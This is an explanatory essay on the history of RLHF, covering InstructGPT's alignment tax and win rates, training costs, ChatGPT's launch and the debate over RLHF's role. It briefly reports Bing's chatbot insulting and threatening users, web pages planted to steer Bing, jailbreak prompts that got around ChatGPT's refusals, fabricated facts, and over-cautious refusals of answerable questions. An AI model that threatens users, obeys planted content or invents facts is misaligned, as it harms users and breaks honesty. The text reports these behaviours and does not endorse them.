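|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
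| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without the pretraining term (the one with γ), reinforcement learning lowered the model's score by a quarter on SQuAD and by a third on translation. Adding the term prevented most of this loss. At each update, the researchers combined PPO's adjustment with one that made the model better at predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. They used eight pieces of this text for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. Labelers liked the resulting answers about as much as those from the model trained without the term.

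A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, since it also keeps the model close to its starting point. The researchers tried this on the smallest model, measuring the penalty against the original GPT-3. Even with β at 2, a hundred times the usual value, performance on SQuAD and DROP did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty is computed only on the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve skills those prompts rarely require, whereas the pretraining data covers far more kinds of text.

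Adding pretraining data only partly fixed the problem. When the prompts contained no solved examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, InstructGPT scored 15.2, and the version trained without pretraining data scored 13.1. The supervised model scored 15.8, so training it to imitate labelers was enough to cause most of the loss. OpenAI's announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities" was therefore too strong. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful, writing that InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. They also warned that the pretraining text might bring back undesirable behavior found on the web, and suggested filtering it.

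The tax may not have mattered much to customers. Classification and question answering, which benchmarks tend to measure, made up only about 18% of their use of the models, and customers who wanted advertisements or stories would hardly have noticed a lower score on DROP.

Researchers still work on the problem, though often with other methods. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the standard objective as the reward minus the KL penalty, with no pretraining term. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) selects which human comparisons to train on, and measures how much alignment the model gains and how much it forgets. The term "alignment tax" is also used more broadly now. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes losses in factual recall and creativity, and *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term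 for aligned models' tendency to give very similar responses.

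## The small model that labelers preferred to GPT-3, and its commercial meaning

In the best-known result of the InstructGPT project, labelers preferred answers from its smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project had produced a similar result, but its larger model had learned to imitate human-written summaries. In 2022 the difference in size was more than ten times greater, and the larger model had no training in following instructions.

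### What the labelers compared

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. For each model, they measured how often labelers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which was fine-tuned only on demonstrations. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. A score of 50% would mean that labelers preferred a model's answers as often as the baseline's.

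Plain GPT-3 came last. It did better with a few-shot prompt, which places a few solved examples before the instruction to show the model how to respond. To find a good prompt, two of the researchers held a contest in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates. The prompt that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model won. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations worked better than prompting, and adding reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improved the results further.

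The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the winning prompt. The researchers did not claim that the small model also beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Their head-to-head figures compare the largest InstructGPT with other models of the same size. FLAN and T0, in the last two rows, are public collections of language tasks with written instructions.

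| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after SFT on demonstrations | 73% (±2) |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0 | 79% (±4) |

Labelers also recorded that the InstructGPT models followed explicit limits, such as answering in two paragraphs or less, more often than GPT-3 did, and missed the task altogether less often. This probably explains much of the small model's success. GPT-3's greater knowledge didn't help customers when it responded to a request with a list of similar requests.

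### Following instructions without knowing more

The small model had less knowledge than GPT-3. EleutherAI, a group that does AI research openly, ran OpenAI's commercial GPT-3 models through public benchmarks to estimate their sizes, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Babbage's scores closely matched those published for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Davinci's matched those of the 175-billion-parameter version. On HellaSwag, the test of choosing a plausible continuation, Davinci scored 78% and Babbage 55%. On predicting the last word of a passage, they scored 75% and 62%.

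Human feedback could do little to close such gaps. OpenAI wrote that its training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It thought the method had a limited ability to teach new ones, because it used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining.

In one example from the paper, training made GPT-3 more dependable at discussing code, which it could already do. When the researchers asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 answered about half the time. In the sample they published, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. The largest InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly.

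The test prompts also favored willingness to attempt a task over knowledge. More than half of customers' prompts asked for new writing or brainstorming, where a small model that tries can produce something usable. If most customers had asked hard factual questions, the small model's lead might have shrunk or disappeared.

### Whose prompts and whose judgments

Customers had written the main test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, so the wording suited models that follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, most of which were not phrased as instructions. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This largely answers the objection, since these customers wrote their prompts to get good results from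 GPT-3.

The judges were a small group who had also supplied the training data. But labelers hired separately also preferred InstructGPT of every size to GPT-3 by a wide margin, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the original group. So the result does not depend on the tastes of the people who trained the reward model, though it still depends on contractors from the same two sources, who had to guess what a customer wanted.

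A more serious limitation is that the small model had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT alone clearly improved on GPT-3, so the headline comparison overstates what reinforcement learning contributed. As with the 2020 summaries, the researchers also did not test what labelers could have achieved by writing more demonstrations instead of ranking answers.

The comparison with FLAN and T0 tests whether any training on instructions would have worked as well. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each dataset. The resulting models beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, but they did worse than the supervised model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts.

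The researchers gave two explanations. Public collections favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and answering questions, which were a small part of customers' use. They are also less varied than customers' requests. Both explanations concern the choice of examples, so the result is better evidence for training on customers' own kinds of tasks than for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT also had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts, though from different customers.

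### The cost of each answer

To produce a token, a language model like GPT-3 uses nearly all its parameters, each in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The work per token is therefore about

2 × the number of parameters

That comes to 2.6 billion operations per token for the small model and 350 billion for the large one. A 200-token answer takes about 0.5 trillion operations on the small model and 70 trillion on the large one, or 135 times as many. The models' memory needs differ by the same factor. At two bytes per parameter, the small model needs 2.6 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics processor, while the large one needs 350 gigabytes and several processors.

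OpenAI's prices reflected part of this difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*, a million tokens cost $60 with the large model, Davinci, and $1.20 with the small one, Babbage, until September 2022, when OpenAI cut the prices to $20 and $0.50.

Fine-tuning also saves customers from sending long prompts. A few-shot prompt includes solved examples that the model has to process with every request, whereas fine-tuning is a one-time expense. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that few-shot prompts made a request between 5 and 50 times as expensive to run in three cases they examined.

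Ouyang and colleagues compared this compute with the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, measuring both in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| InstructGPT, with reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

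The table leaves out human labor. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts it at about 20,000 hours of human feedback, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. At $15 an hour, the minimum that The News reported for OpenAI's contractors, wages would come to $300,000, not counting agency fees or the researchers' time.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded from these figures that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers brought. Andresen reports that Ouyang also suggested, in his talk for Scale AI, that it could make more sense to spend money on human feedback than on compute. Scale AI had supplied some of the labelers, so it had a commercial interest in that advice.

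InstructGPT's training was cheap because OpenAI had already paid for GPT-3, which contained the knowledge that fine-tuning brought out. The figures show that human feedback was the best use of the next dollar for a company that already had a large pretrained model, but they give no reason to think it could replace pretraining.

### The new default on the API

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, after more than a year of testing with customers. The company wrote that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

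Companies had long fine-tuned models on human data before selling them, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. They wrote that other companies wanted a model that did well on their own application, whereas OpenAI wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. They argued that having real customers let them find out which techniques worked, but admitted that improving current models does not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

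By this account, the same training could be product development at one company and safety research at another. The distinction reasonably describes the companies' motives, but a customer choosing between two models could not have detected it.

Low costs also mattered to the safety argument, because a high alignment tax would have discouraged developers from using the method. Ouyang and colleagues considered their results good news about the size of that tax, and OpenAI could now go further and present alignment as a commercial advantage.

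Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat in an interview that "from a simple market perspective", the "safer, more aligned models" were doing much better. He added that work on alignment would keep increasing the capability of OpenAI's models. This is an early and unusually direct example of a cited benefit, an advantage that a company attributes to the method after adopting it. The evidence supports "more aligned" if that means better at following instructions. The evidence for "safer" is weaker, because the toxicity results were mixed and the model complied with harmful requests.

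The models OpenAI sold were also trained differently from those in the paper. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that the commercial versions used the same human feedback data but "a similar but slightly different training method". It later described the method, in an index of its models, as supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Human judgments therefore still shaped the commercial versions by selecting the examples they imitated, but OpenAI did not train them with PPO against a reward model, the technique at the center of its announcement. Because of this difference, the paper's win rates are only an approximate guide to what customers received.

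### How customers and the press read it

Jan Leike, who by then led alignment research at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that customers were already sending about half of the API's traffic through InstructGPT before it became the default. Their choice is useful evidence because they knew what they wanted from the model, while labelers had to guess. The figure is less informative about small models, since Leike did not break it down by size.

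Seven months later, OpenAI reported that customers on average preferred InstructGPT, but some found its responses "significantly less creative" than those of the pretrained models. The company had not noticed this in its tests on public benchmarks.

Much of the press coverage began with safety. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) described aligned AI as more honest and less toxic or biased, but also reported that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI's answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation* (2022) presented the model in its headline as a response to public criticism. It also highlighted the small model's success as an example of better training beating greater size.

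Others focused on what businesses would want. Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (2022), from his newsletter for the business magazine Fortune, described the API as OpenAI's only commercial product. Kahn thought that once performance was good enough, most businesses would care more about a safe and trustworthy model than about the highest test scores. The customers' preference suggested to him that academic benchmarks were a poor guide to what businesses needed. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022), written for software developers, acknowledged that GPT-3 often did better on benchmarks but similarly called human preference a better predictor of real-world performance.

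Some reports confused the small test model with the product. Kahn described InstructGPT as a much smaller program than GPT-3 that was cheaper to train, and The Decoder wrote that it "has only 1.3 billion parameters". OpenAI sold InstructGPT in several sizes. According to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, prices ran from $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, depending on speed and capability, the same range as GPT-3's. A customer who moved from the largest GPT-3 to the largest InstructGPT therefore got a model that followed instructions better at the same price, and could save money only by choosing a smaller one.

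Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI who had no part in the project, told VentureBeat that the performance was impressive. He noted that it was among the first uses of RLHF in a consumer product, and expected the method to become standard for many tasks. VentureBeat criticized OpenAI for not investigating how labelers' backgrounds might have biased the training and the tests, citing research in which annotators tended to rate phrases in African-American Vernacular English as toxic.

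### Small models after InstructGPT

Davidson and colleagues later tried to express the gain in terms of compute. They asked how much more training compute a model without a given post-training improvement would need to match a model with it. If a fine-tuned model performs as well as one pretrained with five times as much compute, the compute-equivalent gain from fine-tuning is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that human feedback improved InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have. The equivalent increase was more than 130-fold on some other language benchmarks, but many showed no gain. The estimated benefit was largest for the behavior that human feedback targeted. They derived these estimates from other researchers' published results and did not have high confidence in any single one.

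Researchers also examined other ways for small models to catch up. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The tools supplied information and calculations that the small model could not reliably produce on its own. Another approach was to train a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations, which produced an estimated gain of about 10 across a range of benchmarks.

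The size comparison with GPT-3 made the small model's achievement look larger than a comparison with a more efficiently trained model would have. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that large language models of that generation had trained on too little text for their number of parameters. A considerably smaller model could match GPT-3 without any human feedback if it trained on more text. "A hundred times smaller" was still accurate as a count of parameters and as a rough guide to the cost of serving a model.

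## ChatGPT's launch and how much of its success came from human feedback

On November 28, 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a language model for software developers that it had trained with PPO against a reward model. Two days later it released ChatGPT, which came from the same family of base models and had similar training. Text-davinci-003 was an upgrade for OpenAI's existing customers, while ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. RLHF alone can't explain that difference, since OpenAI used it to train both models, but ChatGPT might still have failed without it.

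### OpenAI's models before ChatGPT

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for models trained in different ways, and few people outside the company knew how each was trained until it published an index of its models in late 2022. Ye, Chen and colleagues used that index to describe the models they tested in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023).

| Model | Base model | Training after pretraining |
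|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | The same method |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 series | PPO against a reward model |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 series | SFT on conversations, then PPO against a reward model |

Code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series, had trained on ordinary text and on billions of lines of computer code.

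OpenAI called the method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". FeedME drops badly rated answers from the training data, so the model learns nothing from them, whereas PPO makes such answers less likely.

Outsiders could not tell the two methods apart from the results. For months in 2022, people who studied text-davinci-002 blamed RLHF for its tendency to give nearly the same response repeatedly, then corrected themselves when they learned how OpenAI had trained it. But Leike said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of earlier models, without saying how OpenAI had trained those. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may still have picked up its effects by imitating their answers.

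### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser. People usually have follow-up questions, and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant, so Schulman's team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They spent most of 2022 working on it.

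According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), labelers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, using a model's suggestions to help write the replies. OpenAI converted its InstructGPT data into dialogue form, combined it with these conversations, and used the result for supervised fine-tuning.

Labelers then talked to the chatbot. OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked labelers to rank them. As with InstructGPT, OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model for PPO. It went through this process several times but did not disclose how many conversations or rankings it used.

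Schulman thought that the chat format had improved the data. Labelers for the earlier models had to judge how helpfully a model completed a piece of text, which he considered a poorly defined task for both the labelers and the model. But most people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk. He thought this gave the chatbot a more coherent personality and a better sense of its own limits.

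Labelers' preferences also contributed to some of ChatGPT's less welcome habits. OpenAI admitted that the chatbot was often too wordy, partly because labelers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough and partly because of over-optimization. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven's (2023) oral history for MIT Technology Review, Leike said that nobody had deliberately taught it to begin answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but that labelers had ranked such answers highly.

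Neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning stopped the model from inventing facts. OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. In supervised training, the right answer depends on what the model knows, so when a labeler writes down a fact the model never learned, the model gets practice in stating things it has no basis for.

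### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview". Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tried it beforehand and liked it, but "no one really raved about it". The staff were more excited about GPT-4, which had finished training in August. Mark Chen, later OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on an OpenAI podcast (2025) that Ilya Sutskever had asked the chatbot ten hard questions the night before the launch and got acceptable answers to perhaps five.

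Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in 2025 that OpenAI had found it hard to learn from the API, because every change to a model broke customers' applications and users' reactions reached the company only through developers. Volunteers on the staff, he said, made prototypes for the public, including a meeting assistant and a coding tool, but testers kept wanting to use them for other things. The volunteers therefore decided to release something open-ended, and Turley gave them ten days. They chose chat because it was the simplest thing to ship. The plan was to collect data over the holidays and then wind the service down.

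Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. Andrew Mayne, who hosted OpenAI's podcast and was at the company's Christmas party that year, remembers the chief executive, Sam Altman, telling staff that interest would die down.

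On February 1, 2023, Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after its launch. About 13 million people a day had visited that month, more than twice as many as in December. The UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. The 100 million figure is approximate because they used web traffic data from the firm Similarweb, not OpenAI's own count.

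The staff's low expectations are some evidence against a large effect from RLHF, since they knew how it had changed the model and still did not expect a hit. But they were poor judges of how new users would react to it. Chen thought that people who build models get used to each improvement so quickly that they stop noticing it, and many of the staff had already seen GPT-4.

### What the builders credited afterwards

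Heaven called RLHF "ChatGPT's secret sauce". The builders Heaven interviewed were less sure. Leike said of the chatbot's popularity, "Honestly, we don't understand." Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks differed little from those of earlier models, but it was more accessible and better at working out what people wanted. Liam Fedus, another builder, said that the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

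Leike came closest to crediting alignment. He said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, but OpenAI had made this one "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". As examples, he said that it talked in dialogue, that people could easily reach it through a chat page, and that it tried to be helpful. The chat page didn't come from labelers' rankings, so if alignment includes the user interface, his remark is little evidence of how much RLHF contributed.

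Schulman gave Manke three explanations for ChatGPT's success: it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, it made things up less often, and people learned from each other how to use it. The last effect depends on having many users. Answers in a chat window are also easy to share, and Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after the launch.

### Habryka against Christiano

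In early 2023, Christiano wrote that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' profits, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's launch. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so most of ChatGPT's success had to come from RLHF.

Christiano replied that this overlooked several changes. GPT-3.5 was a much better model than GPT-3. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users rather than serve developers, and had made it easy for anyone to try. The public had not noticed how far language models had come since 2020, so a free demonstration was bound to surprise people. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

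Habryka doubted that anyone could have written the necessary dialogues. He thought that the hardest part of selling a chatbot was preventing it from saying outrageous things, and that people can mark down a bad answer more easily than they can write examples covering every way to go wrong. Christiano answered that OpenAI's method also included written examples, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were weak.

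Habryka believed that ChatGPT had set off a dangerous race between Google and Microsoft, and he held the safety researchers who had developed RLHF partly responsible. Christiano, the best known of them and the method's main inventor, was in the odd position of arguing that people overrated it. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to investment in AI, and Christiano was willing to accept that figure once he understood that Habryka put total AI investment at between $200 billion and $500 billion.

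### Comparing text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is the closest thing to a test of PPO against supervised training on the same family of base models. Scale AI, which supplied human feedback to OpenAI, compared them soon after the launch in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* Both models classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002, and about as high as text-davinci-002 had scored with them.

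The result without examples matters more for a mass-market chatbot, because developers may put solved examples into a prompt but hardly any chatbot users will. Scale AI also found that the new model could write rhyming verse, which the old one mostly failed at, and that people preferred the new model's explanations of its own classifications about 75% of the time, even though the old model was given an example. But the new model's summaries were about 65% longer. When asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the old model. As with the 2020 summaries, length may account for some of the preference. Scale AI also had a commercial reason to find that human feedback works.

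Ye and colleagues tested the models on 21 sets of language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Text-davinci-003 was about level with text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on some. The base model, code-davinci-002, was better than both on several. Given three examples and asked whether a laptop review was positive about a particular feature, code-davinci-002 was right 97% of the time, text-davinci-002 85% and text-davinci-003 86%, although the researchers tested the base model on only 100 samples. They concluded that RLHF makes answers more like a person's without making the model better at the tasks.

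Between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, OpenAI kept its supervised method and replaced the base model. In these tests, text-davinci-001 was weaker than the later models on most tasks, so the new base model helped more than the later switch to PPO did. OpenAI warned in its index that models trained by the same method might have had different data, which could also explain part of either change.

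Benchmarks of this kind favor Christiano, but Habryka's side could fairly answer that average accuracy on ordinary questions gives little information about what happens when millions of people, some of them malicious, try to make a chatbot misbehave. A company may care more about avoiding the worst answers than about slightly improving the typical one. The only evidence on that point is statements from the people who built ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests through training on human preferences. This was a change from InstructGPT, whose researchers had left refusals for later. But OpenAI also ran a separate filter to block or flag unsafe content, and users soon found prompts that got around the refusals.

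Schulman was more specific when Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. He thought that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model cannot imitate them perfectly, however good they are. But he said that people who repeatedly edited the model's own answers and trained it on the corrected versions "could have gotten pretty close", though not easily. Schulman invented PPO and had no obvious reason to understate its importance. His answer mostly supports Christiano, but the supervised alternative would still have needed the main feature of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback on its own attempts.

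He also said that a model trained with reinforcement learning and released a little earlier would have been "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat page on top. He did not name the model, but his description fits text-davinci-003. It was good at writing and poetry, but less good at sticking to facts and knowing its limits. Both models were trained with PPO, so ChatGPT's advantage in accuracy probably came from its dialogue data. The InstructGPT results are consistent with this, since the models trained with reinforcement learning invented facts more often than the purely supervised ones.

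### Rival chatbots

Google had built chatbots before OpenAI did. Schulman described Meena and its successor, LaMDA, as very good at conversation but better suited to playing a character for fun than to useful work such as fixing a programmer's code. So the chat format alone was not enough to make a useful assistant.

A weaker base model is one possible reason. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) compares text-davinci-003 with published scores for LaMDA's base model and for FLAN, the same base model after supervised training on tasks with written instructions. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LaMDA's base model scored 33%, FLAN 53% and text-davinci-003 69%, all without examples. On SQuAD 1.1, a test of answering questions about a passage, the scores were 23, 80 and 78. Most of the improvement over LaMDA's base model on SQuAD was therefore possible without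 reinforcement learning. On SNLI, text-davinci-003 had a clear lead over FLAN, but this could be due to a better base model or better fine-tuning.

Habryka named Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, as the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system at the time. Anthropic had trained a chatbot with RLHF in 2022 but had not released it to the public, so it had no consumer success from the method.

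The table lists the ingredients that Habryka and Christiano argued about.

| System | GPT-3.5 base model | Trained mainly for dialogue | PPO against a reward model | Free public chat page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | No | Yes | No | No |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is the only one that changes just one ingredient, and neither model was a consumer product. ChatGPT added dialogue training and free access at the same time. Some people who had found text-davinci-002 dull to talk to noticed a clear improvement in ChatGPT on the first day, but the two models differed in three of the four columns. ChatGPT also seemed to keep track of longer conversations, which has no obvious connection with RLHF.

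### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to early users, and Habryka considered it a better test. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened people. Gwern, the writer who had tried preference learning on music, guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations and had not used RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Bing showed what the next-best method could achieve, and the result was not a product a company could sell. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

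The argument depends on a guess about how Bing's model was trained, which neither company had confirmed. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing ran on "one of our next-generation models", that Microsoft had customized the model for search, and that it included advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. Those advances might or might not have included RLHF.

Even if the guess was right, Bing was a poor example of supervised training. It often repeated itself. LaMDA and text-davinci-002 did not have this fault, although neither was trained with PPO, which suggests that Bing's training was careless or its data was bad. Bing also read search results during conversations, and some users planted web pages to influence its answers. ChatGPT could not be influenced this way at launch because OpenAI had dropped its web-browsing feature.

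Bing also had a different base model, which many people assumed was GPT-4, and Microsoft soon confirmed this. Schulman told Patel that the earliest fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were sometimes brilliant but also gave "pretty unhinged outputs". He said OpenAI had made them with everything it used for its instruction-following models, its main reinforcement learning effort at the time. Unhinged replies from an early GPT-4 are therefore weak evidence that Microsoft had left out RLHF. Bing did show that a chatbot with a strong base model and a famous company behind it could still embarrass that company, so some kind of post-training mattered a great deal.

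### The missing experiment

A fair test would start from one base model and give every version the same number of labeler hours. Two versions would train on instructions and two on conversations. In each pair, one would learn only from answers that labelers wrote, edited or gave the top rating, and the other would also go through PPO. Each new user would get one of the four versions at random, through the same free chat page. Researchers would then count how many users of each version came back after a month, and have attackers try to provoke harmful answers from each one.

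This would measure how much each kind of training contributes to a product that people keep using. Word of mouth would be harder to measure, because users of one version talk to users of another. Releasing different versions in different countries would be a rough solution.

OpenAI has never published such an experiment, although it had most of the necessary models in 2022 and the users soon after. Outsiders can no longer repeat even the simpler comparisons, because OpenAI withdrew both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in January 2024. Researchers could run the experiment on a newer open model, but people who have used chatbots for years would not react as the public did in December 2022.

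### Was RLHF the main commercial differentiator?

The claim is more plausible if RLHF is taken broadly to mean all training on human demonstrations, ratings and rankings. A version of GPT-3.5 that lacked this training and answered questions with more questions would not have won 100 million users, and nobody in the dispute thought it would have. But OpenAI had sold models with that kind of training since 2021 without attracting the general public, so the training did not set ChatGPT apart from the company's earlier products.

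The evidence suggests that RLHF in the strict sense, with a reward model and PPO, contributed usefully to ChatGPT's success but was not decisive. Text-davinci-003 followed bare instructions and wrote verse better than its predecessor. PPO may also have made ChatGPT safer to release to the public, though nobody has published a measurement of that. But Christiano and Schulman, who both helped develop the method, independently judged that careful supervised training could have come close to the same result.

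Free access and the chat format are a more likely explanation for why the public noticed in December 2022 and not earlier in the year, since comparable models had been on the API for months. This is still an inference from timing. It also doesn't separate two effects of the chat format, which made the model easier to use and gave labelers a clearer idea of what to reward.

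## How companies described the benefits after adopting the method

Outsiders cannot measure how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success, but the companies that adopted the method published accounts of what it did for their models. Like OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, these accounts came from people who had a product or a research program to promote and who chose what to measure. Still, the benefits each company put first show what it most wanted readers to notice.

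### Helpful, honest and harmless

Much of the vocabulary came from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed calling an AI "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for details it needs, and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not claim abilities it lacks. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

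Askell and colleagues chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. They deliberately kept the definition broad so that people could test a general-purpose assistant in any way they liked, whereas most alignment research at the time dealt with specialized systems, small parts of the problem, or theory.

The terms "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" rest on a more abstract idea, that two agents are aligned to the degree that they rank outcomes in the same order. Askell and colleagues argued that for a single person the three qualities come close to being one. If harm is never in a person's interest, and failing to provide a benefit always counts as harm, then being helpful and being harmless are the same thing. Honesty follows because people value it. Conflicts between people are harder to remove, since an assistant cannot serve both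 a person who wants to build a bomb and the people it would hurt.

The definition made product quality part of alignment. Under it, a chatbot that gets better at editing emails becomes more aligned because it is more helpful, even if it is no less dangerous. Leike and colleagues had already defined alignment in 2018 as behaving in line with the user's intentions, but they were planning for agents whose work people could not judge unaided. Developers could apply the new definition to a product they were about to sell, and measure much of its alignment by asking people which answers they preferred.

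Askell and colleagues saw some of the risk in this, warning that progress on alignment might become "an excuse for carelessness" and that people might distort the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" beyond their original meaning. They also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that always responds to correction and carries out instructions as people meant them. They noted that they had not selected the criteria "with AI security in mind", meaning safeguards that limit the damage when a system is not fully aligned. A helpful, honest and harmless assistant might still lack such safeguards.

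### Anthropic's separate data for two aims

Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described using RLHF to train such an assistant at Anthropic. Two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, took part. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at every turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as toxic language or advice on robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful reply. The main dataset contained about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

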